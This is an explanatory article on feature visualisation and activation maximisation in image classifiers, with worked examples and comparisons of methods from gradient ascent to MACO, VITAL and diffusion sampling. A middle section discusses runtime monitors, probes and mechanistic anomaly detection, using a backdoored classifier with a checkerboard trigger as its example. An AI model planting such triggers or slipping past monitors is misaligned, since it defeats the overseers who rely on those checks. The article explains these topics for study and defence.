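# Feature visualisation and activation maximisation, and their use in monitoring neural networks

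## What does it mean to ask what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes one chosen part of a trained neural network respond as strongly as possible. Feature visualisation adds constraints to this search so that, for an image network, the result is a picture a person can interpret. Researchers use these pictures to make a first guess at what the part contributes to the network. The guess doesn't necessarily help them monitor a running network, because monitoring means judging each new input as it arrives, and the search can be done without new inputs.

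### The parts of an image classifier

A network can be trained to sort photographs into two classes, cat and dog. A photograph 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, is a list of 30,000 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the results. The last layer produces two scores, one for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the higher score. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts slightly, over many labelled photographs, until mistakes become rare. The weights don't change after training.

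The smallest part of a layer is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. In a convolutional layer, a common building block of image networks, each neuron covers only a small patch of the image, and the layer repeats the same neuron, with the same weights, at every position. Together, these copies form a channel. If their weights match a vertical edge between dark and light, the channel produces a map with high numbers wherever the image has such an edge.

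A unit is either one neuron or one channel. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input, which is a single number for a neuron and a map of numbers for a channel. Usage is often looser. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

Suppose a neuron deep in the network has an activation of 2.0 on a photograph of a tabby. Brightening one pixel slightly might raise the activation to 2.001, while brightening another might lower it. The gradient, a term from calculus, is the list of these sensitivities, one for each of the 30,000 numbers in the picture. A computer can calculate all of them in a single backward pass through the layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) says the gradient describes how to change each pixel's colour to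 increase the neuron's activation. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights and keeps the pictures fixed, whereas feature visualisation changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

### From a cat's cortex to an optimisation problem

The question is older than artificial networks of this kind. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, projecting small spots onto the retina and getting almost no response. One cell had not responded for three or four hours when they slid a glass plate with a black dot on it into the apparatus, and the cell began to fire rapidly. Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that the cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the glass's edge, not to the dot, and that it fired only when this line lay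 within a narrow range of orientations. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) was their first paper on such cells.

They found the effective stimulus by accident, because it was not among the stimuli they had prepared. Anyone who tests a cell or a unit on a fixed set of inputs also risks missing the input that would activate it.

Their later work distinguished two kinds of cell. "Simple" cells responded to a line only if it had the right orientation and position. "Complex" cells also needed the right orientation, but they responded to the line anywhere in the patch of the visual field that the cell covered. A full answer to "what does this cell respond to?" therefore has two parts, which neuroscientists still treat separately. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* calls them selectivity (the features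 that evoke the greatest response) and invariance (the changes to those features that leave the response high).

DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write a cell's firing rate as an unknown function *f* of the stimulus *x*. They define the optimal stimulus as the *x*, among those the experimenter can present, for which *f*(*x*) is greatest. Experimenters cannot read the gradient of *f* directly from a living cell. Early experimenters, working on the visual system of the frog, estimated it by making small random changes to the stimulus, noting which changes went with faster firing, and shifting the stimulus in that direction.

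In an artificial network the weights are open to view and the gradient is exact. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used this to restate the question as an optimisation problem, and gave the technique the name "activation maximization". With the network's parameters θ held at their trained values, and $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ standing for the activation of unit *i* in layer *j* on input *x*, they looked for

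$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \;:\; \|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

The expression "arg max" means the input at which the activation is greatest, not the greatest activation itself. The condition under it fixes the overall size of the input at a chosen number ρ, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average size of the images in their dataset.

A neuron with two inputs shows why the size of the input must be limited. Let its activation be $3x_1 + 4x_2$. Without a limit there is no maximum, since doubling both inputs doubles the activation. If $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ must equal 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5 and has the same proportions as the weights. The best input for every unit in the first layer is likewise a picture of its weights. No such formula exists for deeper units, so the search has to follow the gradient upward step by step. DiMattina and Zhang describe the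 same need for a limit with living neurons, where raising the contrast of a stimulus alone often makes a cell fire faster.

Erhan and colleagues worked with networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the approach to image classifiers. Deep learning has since influenced neuroscience in turn. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* notes that some neuroscientists now train a deep network on a living neuron's responses during an experiment and use it to find the stimulus that excites the neuron most.

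The formula assumes that the response has a single peak, which DiMattina and Zhang question. If a cell is sensitive to changes in one direction but not in another, its best stimuli form a continuous ridge. Complex cells, for example, are insensitive to position. Any one point on the ridge solves the optimisation problem but describes the cell poorly.

### Searching a dataset and optimising an input

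A preferred input is one on which a unit's activation is very high, and there are two ways to get one. The first is to run every photograph in a dataset through the cat-and-dog network and rank them by the unit's activation. The top-ranked photographs are the unit's dataset examples; Nguyen and colleagues describe looking at the top nine as common practice. The second is activation maximisation, which starts from an arbitrary image, often random noise, and alters its pixels to raise the activation. For a channel, one must first reduce the map of activations to a single number, such as its mean. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lists other possible targets, including a whole layer or the score for an output class.

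Dataset search returns real photographs, each with its activation. *Feature Visualization* describes the big advantage of this method as being able to look across the whole range, from inputs that barely activate the unit to those that activate it most. Optimisation generally returns one extreme example, which is a synthetic image.

Erhan and colleagues began with dataset search but went further because it was unclear how many examples to keep for each unit, how to work out what the examples had in common, and which part of each image caused the high activation. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the last difficulty with a photograph of a bird on a branch. If that photograph ranks highest for a unit, either the bird or the branch may be the cause, and more photographs help only if the collection includes birds without branches. *Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation chiefly because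 it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. An optimised image should contain a branch only if branch-like pixels raise the activation. This argument is sound but incomplete, since pixels can also raise an activation without resembling anything a person would recognise, which is why feature visualisation needs added constraints.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used both methods on a single unit that they took to be a face detector. They showed the 48 images that activated it most, from a test set of 37,000, alongside one optimised image. They considered the two methods' weaknesses complementary. The top-ranked images may reflect noise, while an optimiser can get stuck on an image that no small change improves, even though a very different image would activate the unit more.

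Optimisation can also need far fewer image presentations than searching a dataset. In *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), an optimised search for one unit took 10,000 presentations, while the dataset search used for comparison covered all 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This comparison somewhat overstates optimisation's advantage, because one pass through a dataset gives the activations of every unit in the network, while each optimisation covers only one unit.

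### Inspecting a model and watching it run

Both searches are forms of offline inspection, in which someone examines a model before or between uses, with no live input to judge. The analyst works from the model, perhaps with a dataset, and produces a description, such as a picture or a suspicion that some unit responds to watermarks. The analyst can spend a day on one unit without delaying anything.

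*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a runtime monitor as a component that identifies and rejects unsafe data while the model is in use. The monitor judges one input at a time, using the photograph, the network's answer, the activations in between, or some mixture of these, and must give its verdict before anyone acts on the answer. It also adds computation for every input, including harmless ones. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) presents such checks as an addition to design-stage verification and testing. For AI systems more generally, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares passive monitoring of a model's internals to the content moderation systems already in use.

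A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, shows how much the two tasks differ. Suppose someone has trained the classifier to answer "dog" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner of the picture. An offline inspector has the network and must work out that a trigger exists without having seen the checkerboard. A runtime monitor receives the photograph containing the checkerboard and only has to recognise that something is wrong. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research plan from the Alignment Research Center, predicts that the monitor's task will be "radically easier". The inspector's advantage is that finding a backdoor before release prevents it from being triggered in use.

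Recording activations during use is a third activity, and is easy to mistake for monitoring. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) came with one tool that displayed a network's live activations as the picture from a webcam changed, and another that produced optimised images. The live display runs alongside the network, but it only shows activations. To turn it into a monitor, someone has to add a rule for which activations should raise an alarm.

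### Three meanings of "anomalous"

Such a rule depends on what the monitor is supposed to catch, and writers on monitoring use "anomalous" for at least three things.

The question can concern unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. The boundary is vague. As someone gradually brightens a photograph of a cat, no particular step takes it out of the distribution. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add a distinction from engineering between inputs unlike the training data and operating conditions outside those the designers specified, such as the wrong weather or time of day.

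It can also mean a wrong output. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer, and they want a monitor to reject everything outside that set. A brightened cat that the network still labels "cat" is unfamiliar, yet inside the scope. An everyday photograph of a dog that the network labels "cat" is familiar, yet outside it. Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, because errors do the damage. This is easy to do in testing, with labelled data. In use nobody has Ω(*x*) to hand, so a monitor can only estimate whether the answer is wrong.

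Finally, it can mean behaviour the developer does not want. If the checkerboard is added to a photograph of a dog, the backdoored classifier correctly answers "dog", but the backdoor alone would have produced the same answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a network that can answer "airplane" because of an aeroplane or because of a trigger. Checking whether the answer is correct cannot distinguish these cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to distinguish them by looking for inputs that the model processes unusually, regardless of what the inputs look like. However, an unusual mechanism only suggests unwanted behaviour. A model may reach a harmless answer in an unusual way, and unwanted behaviour may be normal for the model if training instilled it.

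Choosing what a monitor reads is separate from choosing what it should detect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes three targets for monitoring from the European aviation safety regulator: the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. A monitor may read the internal representation to detect unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or a backdoor. This distinction is easy to miss because terms are used inconsistently. That paper uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs whose internal representation lacks the features the prediction relies on, while Guérin and colleagues use the same phrase for errors.

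### Probes and false alarms

One common way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for the cat-and-dog network, collect photographs labelled "indoors" or "outdoors", record the list of activations *h* in one layer for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

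comes out near 1 for outdoor pictures and near 0 for indoor ones. The network itself does not change. A probe that works on new photographs shows that the activations carry the information, and leaves open whether the network makes any use of it.

Probes need labelled examples of the property in question, but an anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) combines the two by fitting an anomaly detector to the outputs of probes at every layer, without any anomalous examples.

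Most monitors of either sort produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Moving the threshold to reject fewer valid inputs means accepting more wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues describe the first mistake as making the system less available and the second as making it less safe. When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who answer the alarms. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000,000 harmless inputs and 100 harmful ones, catches all 100, and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It raises 10,100 alarms, and about one in a hundred is real. The rate also depends on which kind of anomaly the monitor is meant to detect. If the network labels the brightened cat correctly, an alarm on that image is correct for a detector of unfamiliar inputs but a false positive for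 a detector of errors.

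## How does optimisation produce an input that excites a unit?

Activation maximisation searches for an input in many small, simple steps. On their own, these steps produce noise, and every method of reducing the noise adds something to the image that did not come from the unit.

### The objective and the update

Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall size of the input. Most later methods let the size vary and subtract a penalty instead:

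$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

Here *x* is the picture, written as a list of numbers, and *f*(*x*) is the chosen unit's activation on it. The regulariser *R*(*x*) is a penalty that is large for pictures the researcher wants to avoid, such as very bright or very grainy ones. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *x*\* is the picture with the best balance between high activation and low penalty. The formula is still in use. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, *f* is the summed activation of several neurons that contributed to a classifier's prediction.

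Gradient ascent searches for *x*\* by repeating one update:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\big[\nabla f(x_t) - \lambda \nabla R(x_t)\big].$$

*t* is the step number, η is the step size, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of sensitivities to each pixel.

We can reuse the neuron with *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, now treating its two inputs as pixels. The penalty is 0.5 times the squared length, 0.5(*x*₁² + *x*₂²), and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of *f* is (3, 4) everywhere and the gradient of the penalty is (*x*₁, *x*₂), so each step adds 0.1 × (3 − *x*₁, 4 − *x*₂) to the picture.

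| Step | Picture | Gradient of the objective | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | (2.8, 3.9) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.48, 0.49) | (2.52, 3.51) | 3.4 |
| 2 | (0.732, 0.841) | (2.268, 3.159) | 5.56 |
| 50 | (2.986, 3.980) | (0.014, 0.020) | 24.88 |
| Limit | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 25 |

The gap between the activation and 25 shrinks by a tenth at every step. The picture stops changing at (3, 4), where the activation and the penalty push it equally in opposite directions. Doubling λ makes the search settle at (1.5, 2), with an activation of 12.5. The final activation therefore depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the neuron, although in this simple case the settings don't change the ratio between the picture's two values.

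In a deep network the gradient changes with the picture, so the computer recalculates it at every step. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping either after a set number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold.

### Choosing what to maximise

The function *f* can be anything the network computes from the picture. If the target is a channel, the same pattern may appear many times, because the target includes the channel's activation at every position. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. The target can also be a combination of neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between a layer's activations and a direction that represents a labelled concept, such as "boat". *SALVE* (2025) targets the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using only a few of its many features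 at a time.

For an output class there is a further choice. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives both classes a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the cat logit to 5 increases the probability of "cat" to 0.95. Lowering the dog logit to −1 has the same effect. A search that maximises the probability of "cat" can therefore succeed by removing whatever looks like a dog, without adding anything that looks like a cat.

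Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the logit for this reason. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, but leaves open whether this is why, since the softmax may be harder to optimise through. Maximising the probability instead favours features that are distinctive to the class. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. Logits are therefore suited to finding what raises a class's score, and probabilities to finding what separates it from other classes.

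### Why the unconstrained result is noise

Nguyen and colleagues maximised an image classifier's "bell pepper" output without constraining the image. The network labelled the result a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose that each of the 30,000 numbers in a picture has a sensitivity of either +0.01 or −0.01, with signs that vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. If every number shifts by 0.01, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3. This is more than the 2.0 that the neuron in the earlier example reached on a photograph of a tabby. Each change is too small to notice, but gradient ascent makes all of them at once, and because the signs are irregular, the pattern that builds up is noise.

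Researchers call such patterns high-frequency because their brightness rises and falls many times over a short distance. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are broad areas where brightness changes gradually. *Feature Visualization* traces some of the noise to the network's architecture and says that nobody fully understands the rest. Many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to shrink the map, so some pixels are used in more calculations than others, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

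The same calculation produces adversarial examples if it starts from a photograph instead of noise. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate alteration that changes the network's answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe a picture that differs slightly from a photograph of a school bus and that a network labels "ostrich". *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in visualisations of networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which is some evidence that the patterns and adversarial examples have a common cause.

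The noise is a valid solution to the optimisation problem, because the unit does respond to it. But it shows little about how the unit responds to photographs, which contain almost nothing like it.

### Penalties, blurring and random movement

The most direct remedy is to penalise graininess. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. With total variation as *R*, the second term of the update pulls each pixel towards its neighbours. Blurring achieves something similar without a formula for the penalty. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the computer smooths the picture with an operator *r* and then takes the usual step:

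$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \eta\,\nabla f(x_t).$$

Both remedies also weaken real edges. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 contains a clean edge but has a penalty of 1, whereas a uniform grey row has a penalty of 0. A bilateral filter weakens edges less, because it smooths flat areas but largely spares sharp boundaries. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the picture. Fine detail can then still build up, but only where the gradient keeps adding it over many steps.

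Random movement relies on the fact that noise works only when it lines up with the network's grid of pixels. Before each step the computer shifts, rotates or rescales the picture by a small random amount τ, so that it is now maximising an average:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big].$$

Moving a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps the dark and light squares, so the contributions from successive steps tend to cancel. An ear still looks like an ear after the same movement, so its contributions add up. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

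Random movement lowers the activation that an optimised picture reaches. Fel and colleagues measured this effect on FlexiViT, a recent image classifier. Optimised pictures reached an average logit of 12.4 without random movement and 3.22 with it, though the pictures made with it were closer to real photographs of the class. The researcher therefore has to choose a balance between how strongly a picture excites the unit and how natural it is.

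These remedies are still in everyday use. *SALVE*, for example, combines a penalty on large pixel values, total variation and random transformations. But the remedies act mainly on neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the cleaned-up picture for "bell pepper" often contains several shiny green fragments and no whole pepper. The picture alone doesn't show whether the network has learned only the fragments, or whether adding another fragment is easier than assembling a pepper when a search adjusts pixels one by one.

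### Searching in frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradual ones to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. *Feature Visualization* searches over the waves, not the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

The search changes the list *z*, which describes the waves. The fixed list *w* scales each wave, with larger values for low frequencies because they are much stronger than high ones in photographs. The inverse transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ then turns the result into pixels. A similar change of variables removes the typical correlation between red, green and blue, which is why the method is called decorrelated.

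A change of variables leaves the peaks of *f* in place but changes the path that gradient ascent takes towards them. For a neuron with weights 4 and −3 on two pixels, the gradient is seven times as strong along the contrast between the pixels as along their shared brightness, so ordinary gradient ascent builds up contrast seven times as fast. Giving shared brightness a scale of 10 makes each step along it 100 times as long, because the scale multiplies both the gradient and the conversion back to pixels. Brightness then grows about 14 times as fast as contrast, so the search makes smooth changes first.

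It is unclear whether the new variables only speed up the ascent or also constrain its result. *Feature Visualization* gives evidence for both. Ordinary ascent keeps improving if given exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is merely slow. But even without any other remedy, the new variables reduce high-frequency patterns. Part of the smoothness therefore comes from *w*, which the researcher chose.

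### Letting a second network draw the picture

Every penalty implies a view about which pictures are probable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this exact: maximising *f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to

$$e^{f(x)}\,e^{-\lambda R(x)},$$

in which the second factor serves as the prior, an assumption about what pictures look like before the unit has any say. In the two-pixel example that prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Nobody believes that photographs look like that. A learned prior replaces the crude assumption with a model fitted to real pictures.

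Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator *G*, a network that turns a code *y* of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its training had taught it to redraw photographs from the activations they cause in one layer of a classifier, partly by pitting it against another network that learned to tell its pictures from real ones. The search then changes only the code:

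$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[f(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\big].$$

The gradient flows back from the unit through the image and the generator to the code *y*, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. A small change in the code can alter a whole object at once, so the method often draws a complete object, such as a table lamp, where earlier methods drew scattered parts. A weak penalty (λ = 0.005) and a cap on each number in the code keep it within the range that real photographs produce.

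The generator can produce only the kinds of image it has learned to produce. It rendered human and animal faces badly, and its images got worse the more the network under study differed from the classifier used to train the generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose their settings by image quality. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was, so a clear image does not indicate a strong response.

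The method did lead to one discovery that a separate test confirmed. Videos synthesised for a network that classifies human activities jumped abruptly from frame to frame, which suggested that the network was ignoring frame order. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's decisions hardly changed.

### Vision transformers and fixed magnitudes

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. Attention layers move information between patches, and feed-forward layers process each patch's list on its own. Since the model has no convolutional channels to maximise, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) takes the same entry from every patch's list and treats these values as one feature, much like a channel. A 224-by-224-pixel picture with 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 196 activations per feature, laid out like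 a channel's map. The paper concentrates on the feed-forward layers, which in the model ViT-B16 hold 3,072 entries per patch, compared with 768 elsewhere.

The same update can be used on vision transformers, but its results are less reliable. Zhu and Cangelosi ran one Fourier-based procedure with random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Judging by eye, they found that all four gave red and black spots for the "ladybug" class, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Fel and colleagues measured the frequencies, averaging ten Fourier-based pictures for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, while those from older convolutional networks did not. The excess may arise because the boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is very deep.

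Their remedy, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), turns the preference for natural frequencies into a rule. It sets the magnitude *r* of every wave to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big).$$

The search can shift the waves so that their crests form a shark's fin, but it cannot strengthen the fine ones. Fel and colleagues let the search change the phase because people recognise objects mainly from it. Fixing the waves' strengths removes λ from the formula, halves the number of variables and leaves only two random transformations, cropping and a little added noise.

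One comparison of MACO with the Fourier method used 500 class pictures for each of three networks. Six other classifiers each recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of the MACO pictures made for a convolutional ResNet, and between 20 and 64 per cent of the Fourier pictures. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48 to 84 per cent for MACO and 25 to 62 per cent for Fourier. In another test, 174 people chose which of two partly covered photographs they thought a class unit would respond to more. Those who had seen MACO pictures chose correctly more often than those who had seen Fourier pictures, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no generated pictures.

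Cropping and noise again reduce activation. On FlexiViT, the average logit was about 5 with both and 11.7 without them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the magnitudes has a less obvious drawback. If a network relies on a pattern that photographs rarely contain, an informative picture may need frequency magnitudes unlike those of photographs, which MACO cannot produce.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

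MACO pictures can have natural frequencies and still repeat one motif across the whole frame, since each copy adds to the activation. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) drop the unit's activation from the objective and instead look for a picture whose activations, in several layers of the network, have the same spread of values as those of real reference photographs. For a class unit, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that excite it most.

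The method compares the two sets of activations by sorting them. For example, a channel might have the activations 2, 9 and 5 at three positions in the synthetic picture, and 1, 4 and 3 in the reference. The lowest synthetic value is paired with the lowest reference value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, so 2, 9 and 5 get the targets 1, 4 and 3. The loss is the average squared difference, (1² + 5² + 2²) / 3 = 10, and gradient steps reduce it. The loss doesn't depend on where in the picture strong responses occur, but it increases if they occur more often than in the photographs, as they do in a frame full of repeated motifs.

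Real photographs also contain things that don't matter to the unit, such as the grass behind an animal. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before comparing the spreads. Relevance is an estimate of how much the activation contributed to the target unit's response.

In VITAL, the target unit affects the picture only through the choice of references and, where they are used, the relevance weights, so this is no longer activation maximisation in the strict sense. For a class unit in the standard version, the class label determines even the references. The picture for a "ladybird" unit then shows how the network represents photographs of ladybirds, which is not quite the same as what would raise the unit's score.

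Görgün and colleagues tested whether the pictures could be classified correctly by the network under study and by CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. The figures below are the percentages of pictures each model classified correctly. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simpler statistics of the activations, and it does not work on vision transformers.

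| Pictures | ResNet50: same network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-32: same network | ViT-L-32: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

CLIP gives the more informative test, because the network used to produce a picture can recognise it when other networks don't, as DeepInversion shows. On this test VITAL comes close to real photographs. MACO's scores are hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues found. The two teams used different network versions, picture sizes and settings, so some of VITAL's lead may reflect how the other methods were set up. VITAL also did much better on FID, a distance between the activations of synthetic and real pictures, with 59 against MACO's 361 on ResNet50.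 This is weaker evidence, because FID is close to what VITAL optimises.

For 90 units inside ResNet50, the team compared synthetic pictures with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. The chance that a synthetic picture excited the unit more than one of the photographs was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximise activation, but their pictures usually excited a unit less than photographs found by searching a dataset. Under these settings, their constraints lowered activation by more than the optimisation had raised it.

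Two small studies used human participants to compare VITAL with other methods. In one, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of reference images, then described other pictures in their own words. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods, and the descriptions of its pictures were closer to the true class. The comparison with reference images favours VITAL somewhat, because it builds its pictures from similar images. In the other study, 42 people predicted which of two images would excite a unit more. For nine units inside the network, they were right 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. For four class units, the figures were 100, 93 and 90 per cent, and DeepInversion also reached 100. The scores are all so high that this task can't distinguish the methods well.

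VITAL needs suitable photographs and takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For a unit inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes. Its loss does not account for where activations occur, so objects can have the wrong structure. For the vision transformer ViT-L-32, some classes, including "scorpion", were not clearly recognisable.

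### Sampling with a diffusion model

Even with a perfect prior, the peak of a distribution can be untypical of it. Toss a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet nobody will ever see it, because typical sequences contain about 400 tails. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimised pictures have this defect and that one should draw samples instead. If *p*(*x*) is the distribution of natural images, they sample from

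$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}.$$

The constant β sets how strongly the unit's activation tilts the distribution. Among all distributions that reach a given average activation, the tilted distribution is the closest to *p* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For the two-pixel neuron with its bell-curve prior, setting β to 1 gives a bell curve centred on (3, 4). Gradient ascent stopped at the same point, but samples from the bell curve scatter around it and show other inputs that also excite the neuron.

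Their method, EnergyDPS, takes *p* from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. At every step the model also yields an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the finished picture. EnergyDPS computes the unit's activation on this estimate and nudges the current picture towards a higher value:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} f(\hat{x}_0).$$

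Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the picture the diffusion model would have produced without the nudge, and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. The proof that such a procedure samples from $q_\beta$ applies to an ideal correction that nobody can compute in general, so the nudge serves as a practical substitute.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator. They used 100 randomly chosen features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the image model DINOv3, and tuned each method to reach a similar activation, about 15 to 16.5. They then scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality, on which an attractive picture can score well even if it doesn't explain the feature. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same, 6.78 and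 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49.

In a more direct, blinded test, four people and two AI models saw four pictures per feature, described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The reported human averages were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, and both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest. All four people rated EnergyDPS above MACO, but the margins varied widely. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. With so few raters, the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gap.

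Zhou and colleagues' description of MACO also differs from the original method. They expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe optimising pixels directly, whereas the original holds the magnitudes fixed and optimises the phases. If their code follows their description, they compared EnergyDPS with a different and probably weaker method. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture, twice as long as this baseline.

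### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

*Feature Visualization* places these methods on a scale by the strength of the prior they impose on the image. An unconstrained search, at one end, produces noise determined entirely by the network. Choosing an existing photograph, at the other, gives a natural image with much in it that is unrelated to the unit. A stronger prior makes the result more like a photograph and easier to interpret, but more of what the viewer sees then comes from the prior.

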